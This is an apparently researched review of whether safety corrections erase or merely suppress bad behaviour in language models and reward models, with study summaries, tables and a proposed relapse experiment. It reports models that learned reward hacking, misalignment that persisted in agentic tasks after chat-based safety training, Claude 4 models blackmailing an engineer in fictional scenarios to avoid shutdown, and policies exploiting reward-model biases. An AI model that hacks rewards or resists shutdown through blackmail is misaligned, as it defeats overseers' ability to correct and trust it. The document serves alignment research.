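To distinguish conditional learning from suppression, researchers could use as a control a model that misbehaves equally often in ordinary chat and in coding before correction. They could produce one by including bad examples from both contexts in the original training, then checking that the two rates match. They would then correct the model in ordinary chat only and test it again in both contexts. If it now misbehaved more in coding, the difference must have come from the correction, because it was absent before.

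Two comparison models would make the result easier to interpret. The first would receive the chat training without having learned the bad behaviour, which would show whether chat training and the coding format can cause misbehaviour by themselves. GPT-4o without fine-tuning cannot show this, because it lacked the chat training too. The second would learn the bad behaviour and receive no correction. If the corrected model misbehaved as often as the second model in the coding context, the old behaviour would have survived intact there. If it misbehaved less often, the correction might have partly erased the behaviour, or suppression might have carried over from chat.

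### Good in chat, bad in agentic tasks

Much more misbehavior remained after correction in an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues describe. A model trained with reinforcement learning in a realistic pipeline at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. It also became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave it safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled chat.

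Misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled chat but persisted in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts with less human guidance. On some agentic tests, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained.

This result matters more in practice than the 0.41%, because the training was more realistic and more misalignment remained. But it matches renewal less closely. In a renewal experiment, the animal hears the same tone in both chambers. An agentic task differs from a chat question in what the user wants and what the model can do, so chat training may never have addressed the relevant behaviour. The model would then be like a rat that has lost its fear of one tone but still fears another.

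*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that in agentic scenarios the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct seems to have been partly tied to the character it had learned to play, much as extinction is partly tied to the chamber where it took place.

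### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like those in the test, each with an answer in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misalignment on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, misalignment fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

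Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the test the assistant itself faced the dilemma and had to act. Training on the advice examples achieved the same low rate as the large set of test-like scenarios with 28 times less data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The examples looked so different from the test that the model could not have passed simply by recognising the scenario.

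The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misalignment on the test was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. That was a mild test of whether they were permanent, because this training also rewarded harmless behaviour and so did little to encourage a relapse. The tests covered a limited set of scenarios, mostly with Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards hacking.

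Training on documents about good behaviour is not a dependable correction in general. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one version of a model on documents about aligned AIs and another on documents about misaligned AIs. The two versions scored about the same on realistic chat and agentic tests. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because OpenAI used a different model and different documents.

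### Correcting the original subject

Other researchers have corrected models by training them on the same subject in which the bad behaviour began, which is more like extinguishing a fear in the chamber where the animal learned it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

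After further training, the model that had seen secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one that had seen health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject may reverse the earlier learning, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread. This is plausible, but training on secure code would reduce insecure code whether it erased the old habit or overrode it.

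*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared corrections more closely in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Each copy of this model then received one short round of training on 1,712 examples of a single kind. The quality scores in the table are calculated from the differences Epifano reports. The original Qwen model scored 85.5.

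| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | About 22 |
| General chat | 14.9% | About 60 |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% | About 73 |
| Correct answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% | 75 |

Training on general chat roughly halved the misalignment, while training on correct medical advice nearly removed it. Correct answers to new questions worked as well as corrected answers to the old ones, so the model did not need to see a correction for each bad example. The medical scores, which give some evidence about behaviour in the old context, recovered most of the way. The remaining shortfall could be a trace of the bad training, or the replacement answers might have been worse than the original model's own.

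Epifano did not test whether prompts resembling the bad training would bring back broader misalignment, so the study does not show whether the correction removed the tendency or suppressed it. The bad training changed only a small add-on to one layer of the network, so a correction might work differently on a model that had changed throughout.

Replacing bad answers with correct ones before training also lowered misalignment more than deleting them, at least while many bad examples remained. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 19.5%, while deleting the same examples lowered it only to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing half lowered it to 14.1%, and deleting half lowered it to 26.3%.

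A correction can also seem fast and lasting because of an incidental feature of the training data, such as answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

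That second misalignment alone is not evidence that a memory survived, since the same advice had misaligned the model the first time. Faster learning in the second round would be better evidence, given a suitable comparison model. The objection about length applies less to Epifano's corrections, because each kind of training used roughly the same amount of answer text.

### What carries over to a reward model

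These experiments tested only policies, and none measured a learned score. Emergent misalignment may also be unusually easy to correct. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that is active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in models trained on bad data. If much of the bad behaviour depends on a few such features, a small number of good examples might be enough to weaken them. A reward model's preference for long answers may not depend on so few features.

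Any error that remains after correction should be easier to measure in a reward model than in a policy. Researchers have to sample hundreds of answers from a policy to find misbehaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.41%. With a reward model, they can compare the scores of a padded answer and a concise one on every kind of prompt and detect even a small remaining preference for padding.

However, a small remaining preference could do more harm in a reward model than in a policy. A policy that misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers in some context will keep doing so at about that rate if nobody trains it further. But if a reward model slightly prefers padding, training a policy against it could make padding a habit in that policy. Developers therefore need to test a repaired reward model on the kinds of prompt where it first learned the error. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who does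 not know the bad training data is unlikely to guess which contexts to test, but developers who still have the original preference pairs can search those pairs for the contexts.

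## Repairing flawed reward models

Suppose developers repair a reward model that overrates padded answers, but the policy they train against it still turns out badly. The reward model's old preference may have returned, so that the policy is padding its answers again. The policy may have stopped padding but started to sound overconfident, because the reward model also overrates confidence. Or the policy may be writing answers longer than any the developers tested, where the repair never worked. Only the first case is a relapse, and each needs a different remedy.

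### Retraining on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues tried to fix a reward model for clinical counselling by retraining it on examples of its own failures. When they trained a policy against the original model, the reward kept rising, but quality on a separate benchmark, scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 bad habits that another language model had identified.

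The team retrained the reward model on new data, about a third of which paired replies that showed none of these habits with replies to the same prompts that showed at least one. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed. A policy trained against the new model improved at first and then got worse, as before.

Most of the habits that the new model rewarded resemble old ones, although Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different. Six of the 15 habits on their new list closely match old ones, including asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before asking a question, lecturing on the clinical rationale, and offering a menu of possible answers. Another five are looser variations on old habits. Only four seem clearly new, among them one-word replies such as "Night." and empty sign-offs.

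The one-word replies may be a side effect of the repair. Most of the 20 original habits add words, so a very short reply avoids nearly all of them. The new pairs therefore probably trained the reward model to score short replies higher, even those a patient would find cold.

The recurring habits are only weak evidence of a relapse. Baldo and colleagues do not say whether the retrained model started from the old model's weights. If it did, some of the old preferences may have survived. If it didn't, it could have relearned them from the original pairs, which still made up two thirds of the data. The lists also do not show how common each habit was, so the retraining might have made asking several questions at once much rarer without eliminating it. The instructions to the language model that compiled the lists gave "stacking multiple questions" as an example of what to look for, which made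 that habit likely to appear on both.

Rebalancing the data does not always remove the old error either. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Singhal and colleagues, who balanced preference data for length before training reward models. On one dataset, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On another, it fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

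### Shorter answers and more confident mistakes

A repair can also fix the problem it targets but make the policy worse in another way. In the main experiment of *Reward Bias Substitution*, the researchers trained a small Llama model against a reward model with fixed weights, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran the training four times at each penalty size, then tested the policies on open-ended trivia and multiple-choice questions.

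| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia widened from 24 percentage points to 43. A check of only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. The gap did not widen in training without the penalty, which left policies about as accurate and as confident as the model before training.

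The researchers call this reward bias substitution because the repair redirects the policy from one weakness of the reward model to another. They argue that reward models tend to score confident answers highly and that expressing doubt takes words. A length penalty therefore lowers the reward for expressing doubt, and the policy stops doing it. The reward model did not have to learn anything new, because it could have favored confidence from the start.

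The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Of the 19-point increase in the gap, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may instead have discouraged something that helped the policy answer correctly, which would be overcorrection. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Accuracy at the highest penalty is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

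There is better evidence that reward models have other weaknesses a policy could exploit instead. A separate audit of the same reward model tested 17 suspect features and found 10 that the reward model favored but a strong language model judged unfavorably. They included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. When another team tested a length penalty with a different reward model, the policy still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals.

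### Errors outside the checking data

A repair can pass every check because the checks never reach the place where it fails. Suppose L is an answer's length, measured so that 0 is average, and the reward model adds an unwarranted L³ to its score. The developers' checking data contain only the lengths −1, 0 and 1, in equal numbers. They fit a straight line through the error and subtract it. The slope of the best line is:

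slope = sum of (L × L³) / sum of L² = (1 + 0 + 1) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 1

So they subtract L.

| Length L | Original error L³ | Correction | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The repair is perfect on the checking data, and a larger sample of the same three lengths would not reveal a problem. But three quarters of the error remains at L = 2. If a policy started writing answers of that length, the old preference for length would seem to have returned, although the repair had never fully removed it there.

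The outcome also depends on where the policy starts. The remaining error, L³ − L, rises with length wherever L is above about 0.58, so a policy that starts at L = 1 gains by writing ever longer answers. A policy that starts at L = 0 gains by shortening its answers until L is about −0.58, where the remaining error has a small peak.

Checking a wider range would expose the mistake. If the lengths −2 and 2 were equally common in the data, the best slope would be 3.4, and the corrected model would be visibly wrong at 1 and 2. But a policy in training can always go beyond the range the developers chose.

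Something similar happens with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy's probabilities imply a reward. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Park and colleagues found that this implied reward depended only weakly on length in the original preference data, but substantially in the trained policy's own answers. When they added a length penalty, the answers became shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their implied reward in 11 of 12 settings.

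#### Two length corrections

The same paper tests two published length corrections on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer.

The researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt and selected the one that each reward model scored highest. They also measured the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt. A win rate above 50% means the corrected model picked better answers than the uncorrected one, after adjusting for length.

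| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
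| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve cut the average size of the correlation across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037, as it was designed to do. But the choice that matters is between answers to the same prompt, where the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. On a set of maths problems, the same method left all five models favouring longer answers.

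Removing the direction did better on most models, though it had an advantage because Fein and colleagues had fitted it by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, so they were testing their own method against a rival. They used one standard setting for the curve rather than tuning it for each model. Huang and colleagues' own tests were more favourable, with an average gain of 2.93 points on a standard benchmark across 33 reward models. Both corrections made the AllenAI model's choices significantly worse.

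#### What a fixed test set can certify

*Reward Bias Substitution* also contains a proof that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful repair from a failed one. The proof uses a simple case in which the features of a policy's answers follow normal distributions. The reward model wrongly gives length a weight a, and the repair removes exactly that weight. Training pulls the policy back towards its starting point with strength β. If true quality has a weight of 1, the repair changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

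- change in confidence = −a × c / β
- change in quality = −a × q / β

Here c is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and q is the correlation between length and true quality. Rewarding length also encourages whatever tends to accompany it, and the repair removes that encouragement. When a and β both equal 1, the same repair can have four different results.

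| c | q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but unwarranted confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Because c and q describe the starting policy, all four rows can share the same reward model, repair and test set. Each score on the test set would then be the same across rows, even if a perfect judge had rated every answer in it.

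The proof concerns only what a test set can guarantee, so test sets can still be informative. Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the policies' performance was 0.61 to 0.75, depending on the method. A correlation of that size is useful for choosing between reward models but far from enough to certify a repair.

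A second proof shows that comparing policies trained before and after the repair is enough to distinguish the four results. Developers need to measure true quality and every other feature the policy might exploit. Nobody has a complete list of such features, so even a good result shows only that the error did not move to any feature they measured.

The researchers then examined 30 published works on repairing preference learning, and none had measured enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell after the repair in at least one setting; this count includes the failures in the table of reward models above. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features. The other 13 either did not measure the repair's effect on the policy's quality or did not isolate it. Most of these teams were not trying to meet such a demanding standard, so the survey shows how little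 is known about the repairs, not that most of them failed.

### Adding a correction or removing a direction

An additive repair keeps the flawed reward and learns a second term to put on top of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed one for agents that make sequences of decisions, such as driving. A person writes a simple reward, which may have loopholes. If the reward is average traffic speed, for example, the agent may learn to block the slip roads so that fewer cars join the motorway. The repaired reward is:

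repaired reward = original reward + g

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and g learns from their choices.

Many corrections could fit the same choices, so training also includes two terms that limit g. One keeps g near zero where the original reward ranked the pair correctly. The other applies where the original ranking was wrong and keeps g near zero on the better behaviour, so that g corrects the ranking by lowering the reward for the worse behaviour. Both terms weaken over successive rounds, in case the original reward has errors of another kind.

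Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this method needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce good policies than learning a reward from scratch. Its most useful feature here is that each round collects comparisons of the current policy's outputs. In the worked example, a policy that moved to L = 2 would generate answers of that length, and the next correction could account for them. However, the method has not been tested on language models, where a policy has many more ways to go wrong.

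If a penalty lapses, the error it corrected can return, which may have happened in Baldo and colleagues' experiment on creative writing. Their system added a penalty for overlong stories at step 25 of training and added it again, in slightly different words, at step 45. The system drops a penalty only when a sample of stories no longer triggers it, so the policy had apparently stopped writing overlong stories and then started again.

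Removing a bias from the representation sounds more thorough. Fein and colleagues gave a reward model pairs of answers that differed mainly in one respect, such as verbosity, and recorded the hidden state h from which it calculates the score. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction p, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

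h′ = h − (p · h) p

Suppose the last step of the reward model is linear, so that the score is v · h for some fixed list of weights v. The new score is then:

r′ = r − (v · p)(p · h)

In such a model, removing the direction is the same as subtracting a term from the score, so this repair is also additive and suppresses the error without erasing it.

A length penalty subtracts an amount based on a word count, whereas removing a direction subtracts one based on p · h, the reward model's own internal measure. In the worked example, if the model represented L³ along a single direction, removing that direction would eliminate the error at every length, including lengths outside the checking data. Fein and colleagues found some support for this. Removing a direction they had found using maths answers reduced the correlation between length and score in the older DeBERTa model from 0.611 to 0.067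 on a broad benchmark. But they fitted a new direction for their tests on open-ended prompts, because the best direction depended on the data. Some reward models also seem to encode the same bias along several directions.

Other methods try to prevent the reward model from learning the error during training, which in theory could leave nothing to suppress. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* seeks to recover the hidden factors behind people's preferences and score answers only on the relevant ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* limits how much the model's output reveals about an unwanted feature, which could in principle handle curved relationships such as L³. *Reward Bias Substitution* questions the evidence for both. The first method's guarantee depends on assumptions about hidden causes that preference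 data cannot confirm, and its experiments are small or synthetic. The second method's experiments do not show whether it removed the bias or improved performance generally.

### Biases that remain in current reward models

Reward models still have well-known biases after years of work on these problems. Fein and colleagues tested the five models in the table above, four of which were then at or near the top of a standard benchmark.

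To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems with a short correct answer, a padded correct answer of about 477 words and an incorrect answer of about 184 words. The older DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues could not compare these models with versions from before that correction, so its role in the reversal is an inference.

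The newer models do not penalise length on every task. Skywork Llama 8B, one of the models that penalised padding in the maths test, tended to score longer answers higher on open-ended prompts (a correlation of 0.134). This could be an old preference for length that survived outside the context where it was corrected, much as in renewal, or it could be a justified preference for fuller answers.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, they scored those without such a phrase higher. They also favoured options in some list positions over others.

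Flattery was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model agreed with the user 23.7% of the time and the worst 63.3%. Removing a direction for agreement did not solve this, because whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The reward models also weakly preferred the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

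A removable direction could still carry useful information. Fein and colleagues measured how well reward models' preference for statements of high confidence correlated with their ability to answer the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B. The Llama model had apparently been using confidence sensibly, and the repair removed that along with the bias.

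### An experiment that would test for relapse

None of these studies planted a known bias in a reward model, corrected it by fine-tuning, and then tested whether it returned in old contexts or after more training. Baldo and colleagues came closest, but the biases in their reward model arose from its training data, so they had no exact measure of how strong each bias had been or in which contexts the model had learned it.

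A planted bias should involve something with no bearing on quality, such as ending an answer with "Cheers". Length would be a poor choice, because a good reward model needs to represent it. Researchers would train a reward model on pairs in which the answer with "Cheers" usually wins, using prompts about both cooking and medicine. They could measure the bias in each subject as:

b = average of [r(answer with "Cheers") − r(same answer without it)]

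They would adjust the data until b was equal in both subjects, for example at 2 points, so that any later difference came from the correction.

Next, they would fine-tune the model on cooking prompts alone. Each pair would consist of the same answer with and without "Cheers", and each version would win equally often. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when b is zero, so minimizing it would not make the model penalize the word. They could also train another copy on reversed labels until b reached zero, to test whether reversed labels leave less of the old preference behind than evenly split ones.

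As in the renewal test proposed for language models, the researchers would need two comparison models. One would go through the same correction without ever having had the bias. The other would have the bias and then learn from cooking pairs that never contained "Cheers". With several training runs of each, the researchers could test for the following.

| Test | Result that would suggest surviving bias | What else could explain it |
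|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts, and a third subject such as travel | b is near zero in cooking but well above zero elsewhere | The correction never affected the other subjects, so it had nothing to suppress there |
| More fine-tuning on ordinary cooking pairs without "Cheers" | b rises again in cooking | The new data favour a similar feature, in which case b should also rise in the model that never had the bias |
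| A few new pairs that favour "Cheers" | b rises faster than in the model that never had the bias | The corrected model learns any new preference faster, which an unrelated planted bias would reveal |

The relearning test needs a separate copy of the model, corrected in both medicine and cooking. Otherwise a bias that survived in medicine could speed up relearning in cooking. The researchers should also test copies saved at several points during fine-tuning, since a network's representations can remain after the behaviour they supported has stopped.

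To check for substitution, researchers would measure the scores for other features, such as confidence and flattery, before and after the correction. If a change also appeared in the model that never had the bias, it would be an effect of the extra training.

Finally, they would train policies against the corrected model and the never-biased model, using prompts from all three subjects, and count the answers that ended in "Cheers". A remaining bias of 0.1 points would raise the predicted probability of preferring the "Cheers" answer over an otherwise equal one only from 50% to 52.5%. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss that difference, but a policy might still learn to exploit it.
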